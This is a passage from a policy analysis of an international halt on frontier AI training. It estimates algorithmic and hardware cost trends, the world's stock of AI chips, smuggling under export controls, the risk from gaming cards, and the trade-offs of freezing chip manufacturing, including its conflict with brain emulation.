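The higher figures depend more on things that a halt would remove. Training runs would stop growing, and no stronger models would appear for others to distil. Companies that could not train new frontier models would have little reason to keep spending billions of dollars a year on data. Small-scale work on methods and data would remain. In Patel and Han's experiments, such work reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 1.57 a year, but with an open and growing research community. Improvements to model designs alone reduced it by a factor of 1.24 a year.

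Restrictions on research would lower the rate further. Barnett argues in *The Closing Window* that governments would need some such restrictions for any halt longer than a few months. AI systems that could do research would raise the rate again. No one has observed algorithmic progress under a halt, so any figure is a judgement. A gain of 1.2 times a year is a reasonable working assumption if the restrictions work moderately well, and 1.6 times if small-scale research continues freely. A gain of three times a year would mean that the halt barely affected research.

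### The two trends combined

Cheaper chips and better methods multiply each other's effect. If h is the yearly gain in hardware price-performance and a the yearly gain from algorithms, then

cost after t years = starting cost / (h^t × a^t)

A training run that needs $1 billion of chips today would use about 32,000 H100s at the prices used earlier. These could perform 2.5 × 10^26 operations in three months at their rated speed. If chips keep improving at the recent rate (h = 1.49) and algorithms don't improve, the hardware needed to train a model of the same ability will cost about $344,000 after twenty years. If chips stop improving (h = 1) and algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, it will cost $26 million. If both trends continue, it will cost $9,000.

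| Algorithmic gain a year | Cost after 20 years, hardware frozen | Cost after 20 years, h = 1.49 | Years until the run needs under 10^24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | $1 billion | $344,000 | never |
| 1.1 | $149 million | $51,000 | 58 |
| 1.2 | $26 million | $9,000 | 30 |
| 1.57 | $121,000 | $42 | 12 |
| 3.0 | 29 cents | a hundredth of a cent | 5 |

If the computing power needed falls by a factor of 1.2 a year, the price of the run takes 38 years to fall to $1 million with hardware frozen, compared with 12 years if chips keep improving. If it falls by a factor of 1.57 a year, a small company could afford the run after twenty years even with hardware frozen. A hardware freeze would therefore protect a long halt only if governments also kept algorithmic progress slow.

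The last column does not depend on hardware, because the draft sets its limit in operations rather than dollars. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 1.2 each year, an ability that now takes $1 billion of chips would fit under the present limit after thirty years.

The formula treats the gains as separate, but they overlap. When a new chip handles less precise numbers and engineers adapt their methods to use them, it is easy to count the same saving twice, once for the chip and once for the methods. Byrnes suspects some published estimates do this. The formula also assumes a constant yearly rate, but one or two inventions may have produced most of the past gain.

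### Where the fall has to stop

The bottom row of the table cannot be right. If the computing power needed fell threefold every year for twenty years, the $1 billion run would need only 7 × 10^16 operations, which a single H100 can perform in 72 seconds. With present methods, that is enough to train a model of about 24 million weights on 500 million word fragments. The model would fit in 50 megabytes, while the largest open models take up about a terabyte. It is hard to see how a file that small could hold a frontier model's knowledge. Ho and colleagues also warned that their trend was not good evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones.

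Any given ability must require some minimum computing power, but nobody knows how much. The best available comparison is the human brain. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that a human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. A method that learned as efficiently as a brain could therefore produce a human-level system with training computation at the draft's legal limit.

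Forethought, a research group, thinks training could eventually take less computation than the human brain uses to learn, because people spend little of their lives in focused study and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints. Better data and algorithms might lower the minimum by another four to ten orders of magnitude, to between 10^14 and 10^20 operations, though Forethought calls this a rough note and has limited confidence in it. The lower end is below even the 72-second run, so a halt could not rely on this minimum for much protection. In practice, progress would probably slow long before any physical limit, and a developer would still have to pay for staff, data and failed attempts.

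Hardware prices would matter more if there were a limit to how far better algorithms could reduce the computing power needed. If that limit were 10^24 operations, the cost of the $1 billion run would fall to the $4 million calculated earlier, and only cheaper chips could reduce it further.

### A different kind of learning

Someone might also discover a way of building AI that needs far less compute from the start. Byrnes expects this to happen through algorithms that learn more like the brain does. Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC of that year could run a human-level system at human speed, once researchers had found the right algorithm and spent a few years refining it. Byrnes based the estimate on a count of the signals passing between brain cells, which suggests that 10^14 operations a second would be more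 than enough. The median forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was about 3,000 times higher, although for a less demanding standard of human-level ability.

Byrnes calculates that the ratio of training compute to running compute is about ten million times lower for a brain than an extrapolation from language models would suggest. A brain that performs 10^14 operations a second performs about 10^23 in its first thirty years. An unregistered cluster of sixteen H100s could perform that many in about ten weeks at its rated speed.

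The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has doubted estimates of this kind because they imply that developers could have trained a transformative system years ago. The largest training run of 2019 used about 10^23 operations and trained a program to play a video game. Byrnes replies in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* that the brain's learning algorithm differs fundamentally from that of present neural networks, so there is no reason to expect the two to need similar amounts of compute. On that view, developers in 2019 had enough computing power but lacked the right method. Neither argument settles the matter, because no one has built such a system or shown that it is impossible.

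The computing power needed for a given ability might fall slowly for fifteen years and then drop 250-fold when someone publishes a new method, a pattern that a yearly rate describes badly. The experiments leading to that method might use as little compute as those behind the Transformer, which the MIRI draft's compute rules would allow without approval.

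## The AI chips and gaming cards that already exist

Even a very efficient method needs chips, and the world already has millions of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, or 12 million if they take six.

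The stock tripled in 2025 and is still growing fast. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that total computing power grew 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, it would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Josh You reports in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom alone shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it makes for Google in one quarter of 2026. All these totals are approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a margin of error of about a factor of 1.5 in either direction and does not subtract retired chips.

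### Who owns the chips and where they are

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google had about a quarter of the total and Meta about a tenth. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the computing power they use. This concentration would make a halt easier, because the American government could reach most of the world's AI chips through five companies.

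The remaining 29%, about 6 million H100-equivalents, belonged to smaller cloud companies, a few AI developers, Chinese firms and a sizeable group of unidentified buyers, whom Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* lists as "Other".

Customs records roughly show where advanced AI chips have gone, because nearly all of them pass through Taiwan for packaging. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the computing power shipped since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China's share is 18% by number of chips, since many of its chips are weaker models. Nearly a fifth of the computing power is in other countries, which would all have to cooperate in a search.

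### Why the number of missing chips matters more than their share

A search that found 99% of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would still miss 200,000 H100-equivalents. Training runs often reach only about 40% of a chip's rated speed, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. At that speed, 200,000 H100s could repeat the training of Grok 4, the largest training run known to Epoch AI, in about ten weeks. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

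A training run at the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations would need far fewer chips. About 320 H100s, or one in every 60,000 chips sold by the end of 2025, could finish it in three months at 40% utilisation.

Scher and colleagues use this point against plans to track only newly made chips. Supporters of such plans expect new production to far exceed the existing stock within a few years. But if the stock grew tenfold and governments tracked every new chip, the untracked share would fall to a tenth while the number of untracked chips stayed the same. Their owners could still train everything they could train before, and better algorithms would let them do more.

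### Finding and gathering the chips

The draft would combine several methods, because each misses chips that another might find.

Investigators tracing existing chips would naturally start with sellers' records. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia has said its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Sales to other customers are harder to trace, because chip designers often sell to companies that assemble servers, and the designers' accounts may not show who finally received the chips. Investigators would also need the records of assemblers, resellers and second-hand dealers.

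Governments could then require every owner above the limit to declare its chips, and compare the declarations with the sales to see roughly how many chips were missing and who last had them. Scher and colleagues do not think voluntary declarations would be enough, because some owners would refuse, and the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding chips.

A buy-back would recover chips from owners who mainly care about the money. Buying all 6 million H100-equivalents outside the five big companies would cost about $190 billion at the draft's 2025 price of about $31,000 a chip. That is a little over two months of the world's spending on AI chips and data centres, which Epoch AI expected to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026. The actual cost would probably be lower, because newer chips cost less per operation. A halt could set off a wave of second-hand sales, so the buy-back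 would have to happen before then. It would do little to recover chips from a government or group that wanted them for a forbidden training run.

Electricity use reveals large sites. Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity, or 1.6 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that rate, 200,000 missing chips running in one place would draw over 300 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* implies that New York City uses about 5,000 megawatts on average, so a site of that size would be hard to miss. But 320 chips would draw only about half a megawatt, and 16 only 25 kilowatts. Epoch AI looks for data centres in satellite images and building permits, but in early 2026 the sites it had found accounted for less than half of the world's AI computing power.

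Chips in storage use no power. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in Hong Kong pending permission to enter mainland China. An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so this stockpile would equal 3% of all computing power sold by the end of 2025.

Inspectors can confirm a suspicion only if they know which building to visit. To find it, Scher and colleagues' proposal relies on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers, and lets the United States and China each run its own search. Installing, powering and maintaining thousands of chips takes many people, any of whom might talk, but a group with a few hundred chips needs far fewer people.

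Gathering the chips would be easier than finding them. Most of the known stock is already in very large data centres, where inspectors could monitor it without moving it. Smaller owners would have to hand over their chips or move them to a declared site.

### Smuggling as a measure of leakage

American export controls are the closest thing to a test of how well governments can keep track of AI chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and many have arrived there anyway.

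Public documents reveal only a small part of the trade in restricted chips. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research group C4ADS, found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. Chinese universities and research institutes also bought at least 56 restricted chips over about six months. Kondi considers it almost certain that the true volume is higher, and cites Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025 and whose owners may have ties to China.

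Trade statistics suggest much more smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) treats the gap as a sign of smuggling. At the draft's price, $3 billion would buy roughly 100,000 H100s, or somewhat fewer if the cost of the rest of each server is included.

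The highest estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells data on the chip industry. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. Part of the evidence is that China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman accept that some of this gap arises because China records where a server was made while Taiwan records where it was sent, and that the category includes ordinary servers. Servers coming through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, so they infer that many of the machines contained AI chips.

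At the end of 2025, OpenAI's data centres had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and 1.9 gigawatts of power. At the same ratio, 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, or 2% to 3% of the likely stock at the end of 2026.

A halt should keep better track of chips than export controls have. Under export controls, the chips remained legal to own almost everywhere, and the buyers' government did not want to stop the trade. The American agency in charge had a yearly budget of only $191 million before it asked for more in 2025. Under a halt, both governments would be looking for chips, and owners could not sell computing time openly. But even a tenfold improvement would leave 130,000 H100-equivalents missing, about 400 times as many as a three-month training run at the draft's limit requires.

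### What the 16-chip limit protects against

The draft tolerates small unregistered clusters because they would take too long to train a forbidden model. Sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation perform

16 × 9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second

and therefore need 1.6 × 10^8 seconds, or five years, to reach 10^24. This assumes 16-bit numbers. A group that managed to train entirely with 8-bit numbers would need two and a half years.

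Better algorithms shorten training time. After a tenfold gain in efficiency, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^23, and the same sixteen chips would finish it in six months. To keep the training time at five years, governments would have to cut the limit to 1.6 H100-equivalents. The table shows how soon a tenfold gain could come if algorithms improve 1.2-fold or 1.6-fold a year, the two rates assumed earlier.

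| Total gain from algorithms | Time for 16 H100s to match a 10^24 run of today | Limit that would keep the wait at five years | Years to get there at 1.2-fold | Years to get there at 1.6-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 16 H100-equivalents | – | – |
| 10-fold | 6 months | 1.6 | 13 | 5 |
| 100-fold | 18 days | 0.16 | 25 | 10 |
| 1,000-fold | 2 days | 0.016 | 38 | 15 |

A model that takes 10^24 operations to train today is probably not dangerous, so the real margin is wider. If a dangerous model would need 10^26 operations with present methods, sixteen H100s would take 500 years to train it, and they would still take five years if training became a hundred times more efficient. At 1.2-fold a year, that gain would take about 25 years, so the limit would hold for most of a thirty-year halt. At 1.6-fold a year, it would hold for about ten years. Nobody knows whether 10^26 is right,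 however, and if it is ten times too high, the limit would hold for about thirteen fewer years even at the slower rate.

### Gaming cards

Gaming cards, which are graphics chips for home computers, can also train AI models. Makers sell tens of millions a year, so well over 100 million probably exist, though most are far slower than the best. If 100 million of them averaged a tenth of an H100's computing power, together they would equal 10 million H100s, or half the computing power of all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

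The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, studied whether China could use gaming cards to get round export controls. Its paper, *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, estimates that a data-centre chip would train large models about three times faster than a high-end gaming card in 2025 and five times faster by 2035. But the card costs less than a tenth as much, so it is a cheaper way to buy raw computing power. By these figures, about 48 high-end cards would match 16 H100s and cost less than $150,000, while the H100s would cost $500,000.

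Gaming cards do worst when a large model has to be split across many of them. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card of 2022, has 24 gigabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80. The H100 also has a direct link to neighbouring chips that carries up to 900 gigabytes a second, while the RTX 4090 has to use the computer's ordinary expansion slot, which carries about 64. Gaming cards are also bulky, and Nvidia's licence forbids using them in data centres. IAPS thinks a determined engineering effort could manage these problems. Chinese workshops already add memory to gaming cards and rebuild them to fit in servers.

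IAPS simulated three stockpiling efforts lasting until 2035. A well-funded one could gather hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards, enough to repeat GPT-4's training quickly and, within five years, to reach the scale IAPS expected of the then unreleased GPT-5. Better enforcement could cut the stockpile to about a third. IAPS considers its largest scenario implausible because imports on that scale would provoke new controls. It also expects Chinese buyers to lose interest in gaming cards if China can make enough AI chips.

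A halt would close off that alternative, so these cards would matter more than they do under export controls. Scher and colleagues would still leave home computers alone, because they doubt that governments could monitor these machines and think it would be wrong to try. IAPS supports keeping the legal distinction between gaming and data-centre chips for now, because designers can adjust a chip to fall just outside almost any technical definition. But it would deny exemptions to future cards highly suitable for AI.

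The case for an exemption is good while one card can do very little, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. After a 48-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency, one of today's high-end cards could do what the largest unregistered cluster can do now. That would take 21 years if algorithms improve 1.2-fold a year, eight years at 1.6-fold and less than four at the historical rate of about threefold. If gaming cards also kept improving by a third each year, a new high-end card would reach that level in about eight years even at the slowest of these rates.

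Governments would then have to either inspect private homes or accept that any household could train models up to the draft's current limit for what is safe to leave unmonitored. They could delay that choice by changing the gaming cards on sale. Nvidia has already limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, and IAPS suggests designing them to differ more clearly from data-centre chips. Neither change would affect cards that people already own, so making both changes before the halt begins would help.

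### How the stock would shrink

If factories stopped making AI chips, the existing stock would slowly wear out. Epoch AI says that AI hardware generally lasts several years, but that the exact figures are controversial.

Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100s and reported that faulty chips or chip memory interrupted the training about 200 times in 54 days. At that rate, if every fault destroyed a chip, about 8% of the chips would fail each year and half would be gone after eight years. The true loss was probably smaller, because technicians can fix many such faults by restarting or reseating the chip. But solder joints and other parts weaken with age, so a chip may fail more often as it gets older.

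Spare parts would make the supply of working chips last longer. Fans, power supplies and cables are ordinary goods that a halt would not restrict, and owners could take working chips out of broken servers. High-bandwidth memory is harder to replace because it is built into the same package as the processor, so when it fails the whole module is usually lost.

The next table starts from 50 million H100-equivalents and assumes that production stops completely. The half-life is the time it takes for half of the remaining chips to fail.

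| Half-life | Lost each year | Left after 10 years | Left after 20 years | Left after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 13% | 12.5 million (25%) | 3.1 million (6%) | 780,000 (1.6%) |
| 10 years | 7% | 25 million (50%) | 12.5 million (25%) | 6.3 million (12.5%) |
| 20 years | 3% | 35 million (71%) | 25 million (50%) | 18 million (35%) |

Even with the shortest half-life, enough chips would still work after thirty years for more than 2,000 simultaneous three-month training runs at the draft's limit. Most of those chips should be under guard. If the initial search had missed 130,000 chips, about 2,000 of them would still work.

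Better algorithms could easily outweigh these losses. If they became 1.2 times as efficient each year, after thirty years each surviving chip could do as much training as 237 chips can today. With a ten-year half-life, an eighth of the chips would remain, and together they could train about thirty times as many models of a given ability as the whole stock can now. To offset that improvement, half the chips would have to fail every 3.8 years. If efficiency grew 1.6-fold a year, half would have to fail every year and a half, which is far faster than anyone expects.

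The size of the stock when the halt begins therefore matters more than how quickly it wears out. At the recent growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, one more year of production would offset nearly fourteen years of wear at a ten-year half-life. Governments could also dismantle chips instead of waiting for them to fail, but only the ones they had found. Undiscovered chips might outlast the rest, since a chip kept mostly switched off in storage should wear more slowly than one that runs day and night in a monitored data centre.

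## Freezing progress in chip manufacturing

As chips wear out, the total stock would shrink only if factories stopped replacing them with new and better ones. A hardware freeze can mean any of four measures: a ban on new process nodes (generations of manufacturing technology), a ban on better AI chip designs, a cap on the yearly output of AI chips, or the closure of fabs. Proposals often fail to distinguish these measures, although each would still let something else get cheaper.

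| Measure | What it stops | What can still get cheaper | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new process nodes | Smaller transistors | Better designs on existing nodes | Track lithography machines, examine finished chips |
| No better AI chip designs | Faster, more efficient AI chips | Phones, PCs and gaming cards | Make fabs report what they produce, test samples |
| Cap on AI chip output | Growth of the stock | Computing power per dollar, if designs keep improving | Count memory, processors and finished modules |
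| Closing fabs | New chips of any kind | Used chips | Inspect the closed sites, trace their machines |

A ban on new process nodes would have little effect by itself for some years, because chip price-performance now improves mostly through better designs rather than smaller transistors. Designers would eventually run out of ways to improve chips without smaller transistors, so the ban would have more effect the longer it lasted.

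A ban on better designs would remove more of the growth but would be harder to police, because engineers can work on a design in any office. The MIRI draft bans both new fabrication methods and more efficient AI chips. Scher and colleagues include efficiency in the ban because a data centre that uses less electricity is easier to hide. A design must be made into chips at a fab, so inspectors could check designs there. They could recognise current AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and specialised units for multiplying matrices.

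Gaming cards would still be allowed under a test based on that kind of memory, and if they kept improving, one card could match today's largest unregistered cluster more than a decade sooner. A design ban would therefore have to cover gaming cards too, and the draft allows restrictions on research into consumer hardware that trains AI efficiently.

Even a complete freeze on nodes and designs would allow one more fall in price. Rival makers of an unchanging chip could compete away most of Nvidia's profit margin, which would cut the price of the 130-chip cluster from $4 million to about $800,000. The price would then stay near that level.

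The draft also lets its Executive Council cap yearly production at a level that replaces ageing chips and allows modest growth for approved uses. If half of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents failed within ten years, replacing them as they failed would take about 3.4 million a year, roughly a ninth of what the world probably added in 2026. The cap would have to limit total computing power rather than the number of chips, or manufacturers would meet it by making fewer, faster chips. By making chips scarcer, the cap would raise prices, which would hinder a small group trying to buy them but also make smuggling more profitable.

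Closing the most advanced fabs would affect far more than AI, because phones, PCs and other products use most of their wafers. A narrower measure would keep the fabs open but forbid them to make AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest this as a fallback if governments could not track new chips, though inspectors would still have to confirm that the fabs were not making AI chips.

### Why factories are the easiest point to control

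Fabs print circuits onto silicon with light, and the finest patterns need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and few companies can use them. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips. Most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process that probably only two or three plants can run, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory.

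Cost keeps the number of fabs low. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay that the pseudonymous writer Gwern drafted around 2012 and has updated since, puts the price of a leading fab at $1.5 billion in 1998 and $5 billion in 2010. A plant that TSMC plans for 2028 will cost more than $32 billion. At that rate, the cost doubles about every seven years, which is slower than the industry's rule of thumb but fast enough to drive companies out. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at the 130-nanometre node, but only five could at 22 nanometres.

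A leading fab is also hard to hide. Intel's Fab 42 required 21,000 tons of structural steel and about 10.5 million hours of labour. Another fab in Gwern's essay draws 55 to 65 megawatts, more than a hundred times what the 320 chips that could finish a banned training run in three months would draw. Fabs are also easily disrupted. In 2010, a 0.07-second power interruption at a Toshiba plant cut the world's output of flash memory by 7.5% for the quarter. A makeshift plant with unreliable supplies would struggle to produce anything.

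Gwern contrasts this with illegal drugs, which small laboratories make by methods about a century old. Counterfeit electronics are a closer parallel, since they generally come from legitimate factories that run extra shifts or have the protection of local officials. Cheating under a freeze is therefore more likely to involve a legal fab that makes more chips than it declares, and inspectors would need to be inside the fabs to catch it.

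### Gwern's argument and later proposals

In the essay, Gwern asks how governments could delay brain emulation, which some people consider dangerous. Gwern argues that emulation needs enormous computing power, which depends on Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip. Moore's law depends on mass production in ever more advanced fabs. Governments could therefore slow emulation by regulating these fabs, which are few, expensive and within their reach.

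Stopping research or removing the fabs could freeze progress in chip manufacturing. If research stopped, manufacturers would find a few last savings in existing processes and then stall. Removing the fabs would make research of little use, because people could make chips only in small, expensive batches. Gwern argues that even if regulation pushed production into many smaller plants, it would still serve its purpose of making chips more expensive, because smaller plants would lack the large cost advantage of big fabs.

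The essay's best evidence that disruption can have lasting effects comes from hard drives. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit the region that made about a quarter of the world's hard drives, and Gwern estimates that they set prices back by two years. Prices did not catch up with the old trend afterwards. At the storage company Backblaze, the cost per gigabyte fell by 45% in the two years before 2011 but by only 26% between January 2015 and January 2017. The floods cannot explain all of this slowdown, because drive makers were also merging and had less reason to compete.

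Gwern also compares chips with nuclear weapons. Recent nuclear powers have mostly built crude bombs, which suggests that governments can suppress the most advanced form of a technology more easily than its older forms. This is encouraging for a short halt, but a long one could eventually require governments to control chips that were already primitive when it began. If algorithms became 1.2 times as efficient each year, a chip with a hundredth of an H100's speed could after about 25 years do the work an H100 does today.

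Anthony Berglas had already proposed making faster processors illegal to prevent AI. According to a note in Gwern's essay, he later stopped believing that hardware restrictions could work.

*Implementing a Pause internationally*, by the campaign group PauseAI, proposes a gradual freeze. It would start with export controls and records of chip sales, tighten the rules as hardware and algorithms improve, and eventually ban any further increase in hardware capability. The paper doesn't say when the ban would begin or whether it would cover ordinary computers. It also treats Nvidia as the only source of suitable chips, which was nearly true when OpenAI trained GPT-4 but is not true now.

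In *We need a hardware moratorium now*, Knaan Harpaz (2026) proposes a more drastic measure, an immediate halt to the production and sale of new AI chips for training clusters. Governments would enforce it through controls on EUV machines and agreements with fabs. Harpaz argues that governments cannot control the spread of software and would struggle to find hidden data centres, but can find fabs. Openly available models also match the best private ones within about a year and a half, so safety work inside the leading companies gains little time. To limit the overhang, governments could lift the halt in small steps.

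The existing stock of chips is too large for a production halt to cap the size of training runs, contrary to Knaan Harpaz's claim. A stock of 50 million H100-equivalents could in principle support a run 250 times larger than Grok 4's in about ten weeks. Harpaz also dismisses small-scale cheating because frontier training needs more than 50,000 chips, but accepts, in listing the proposal's weaknesses, that better algorithms could make dangerous training possible on ordinary hardware. A production halt would work only alongside limits on the use of existing chips and on research into algorithms.

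### The evidence from export controls on China

American controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, in force since October 2022, are a partial test of a freeze. They are meant to hold back China's chip industry against its will while the industry advances elsewhere.

Export controls have delayed Chinese chipmaking. *Congress Targets Advanced Chip-Making Equipment To Stifle Chinese Progress in AI Race* (2026), from FDD, a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls, says Chinese firms still cannot make highly advanced chips in large numbers. Huawei claims to be two years behind the leaders. The largest data centre using Chinese chips reportedly had 9,000 of them and was about 1% of the size of the largest American one. Memory is another obstacle. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) says no Chinese manufacturer was producing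 high-bandwidth memory in volume in November 2026, though Huawei was shipping its own from a source it did not name.

But the controls have not stopped progress. Huawei and another Chinese designer, Cambricon, are set to dominate China's market for AI servers as Nvidia retreats, according to Deng (2026) in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China’s AI chip market*. Huawei now expects its next AI chip in early 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, and plans to release a new one every year until 2029, according to Ma (2026) in *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had record sales of $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 91% of them in China, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The last two reports come from a state newspaper, and SMIC also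 makes many simpler chips, so its sales are weak evidence that it has caught up technically.

A lag of a few years is valuable in a race but short compared with a thirty-year halt. The controls have also given China a strong reason to build its own supply chain, which would weaken the choke points that a freeze relies on. Knaan Harpaz argues that China might welcome a mutual freeze because it would lock in a manageable gap. That is plausible, but the terms would be hard to agree on. If the freeze let every country reach today's best node, China could catch up and more governments would be able to make advanced AI chips quickly. If it stopped each country where it was, China would have to accept staying behind permanently.

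The newest American rule closes a gap that for four years had let companies get round limits on chip shipments by renting chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the agency in charge of export controls, issued it in November 2026. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide significant computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits it handles. That equals about 760 H100s, nearly fifty times the largest unregistered cluster the MIRI draft would allow.

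The rule also adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Fabs already have to presume that certain advanced chips are meant for data centres, and the rule gives them fewer ways to rebut that presumption when the designer lacks American approval. A design ban would need a similar check.

Congress is considering tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. On 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026) reported an effort to add the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. The act would give allies 150 days to adopt American restrictions. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), it would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the act "extremely unwise", China's state-run People's Daily Online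 reported in *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026).

China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales. A worldwide ban on new nodes would threaten far more of ASML's business, because chipmakers buy its most advanced machines largely to move to new nodes. The Dutch government objects mainly to another country deciding whether to restrict ASML's sales. A negotiated treaty would address that objection, but someone would still have to compensate ASML or persuade it to accept the loss.

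### Who would bear the costs

Investors and workers in the chip industry would bear the first losses. Knaan Harpaz expects a halt in AI chip production to cost trillions of dollars and probably cause a recession, since AI investment accounted for between 20% and 40% of American economic growth in 2025. Many of the losses would reach ordinary savers through pension and index funds.

A freeze would harm medicine and science more slowly. Data-centre chips are also used for medical imaging, weather forecasting and scientific simulation. Existing machines would keep running, and a halt on training would free many chips for such work, so shortages might take years to appear. The MIRI draft also encourages specialised AI for diagnosis and drug discovery. Researchers would mainly lose the ability to run calculations that are too expensive today but that better chips would have made affordable, and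 nobody can measure that loss in advance.

A freeze's effect on electricity use depends on how much computing people do. If AI chips kept improving in efficiency at the recent rate for ten years, the same calculation would use between a thirteenth and a twenty-ninth of the electricity it uses now. A ban on better designs would give up that saving. But the wider halt would also stop companies from building ever more data centres for training, so total electricity use might still be lower than without the halt.

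A freeze on nodes would be hardest on people who cannot yet afford much computing, since those who already have good computers could keep using them. Gwern warns that it would act as a minimum price for processing power, that poorer countries and small low-power devices would be worst affected, and that slower economic growth leads to deaths. If price-performance would otherwise have grown by 33% a year, computing power that would have cost $100 after ten years would instead cost about $1,700.

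Restrictions that apply only to AI chips would avoid most of this harm, because phones and PCs could keep improving. Under the MIRI draft, however, members could not sell any advanced chips, even those not made for AI, to countries outside the agreement without authorisation. That would put pressure on governments to join, but if they refused, the harm would fall on their citizens.

### The conflict with brain emulation

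If the moratorium is meant to last until brain emulation works, the most awkward problem with freezing chip progress is that it would also slow emulation. Gwern points out that emulation gains most from powerful hardware, because it copies the brain in detail, while AI built from algorithms gains most from new ideas and might need far less computing power. Slower hardware progress therefore makes emulation less likely to come first, while slower progress in algorithms makes that more likely.

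The size of the problem depends on how much detail an emulation needs. The estimates in Gwern's essay range from 10^18 operations a second for a simplified network to 10^43 for a simulation of individual molecules. The table shows what the chips to run one emulation at human speed would cost at the draft's 2025 price, and after twenty years if price-performance grew by 33% a year.

| Operations a second | H100s at rated speed | Cost with hardware frozen | Cost after 20 years of progress |
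|---|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 1,000 | $31 million | $110,000 |
| 10^20 | 100,000 | $3.1 billion | $11 million |
| 10^22 | 10 million | $310 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 10^24 | 1 billion | $31 trillion | $110 billion |

A freeze hardly matters if the low estimates of the compute needed for an emulation are right. At 10^22 FLOP/s, one emulation would occupy a fifth of a stock of 50 million H100-equivalents, and at 10^24 FLOP/s it would need twenty times that stock. These hardware figures may be too low, because scientific simulation often uses higher-precision arithmetic, which an H100 performs more than ten times slower. Emulations could run below human speed on less hardware, but one that thought a hundred times more slowly than a human would be little help in deciding what to do about AI.

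A halt changes the comparison somewhat because it also restricts research on algorithms. If those restrictions worked perfectly, a hardware freeze would delay emulation without giving AI the lead. But some research would probably continue, so the computing power needed for illicit AI would keep falling while the brain remained just as complicated. A freeze would make each year of the halt safer, but it could also prolong the halt by delaying emulation.

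The draft could also obstruct emulation directly. Scher and colleagues list connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring, among the fields that governments might restrict if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. Supporters of emulation would need a clear exemption for connectomics.

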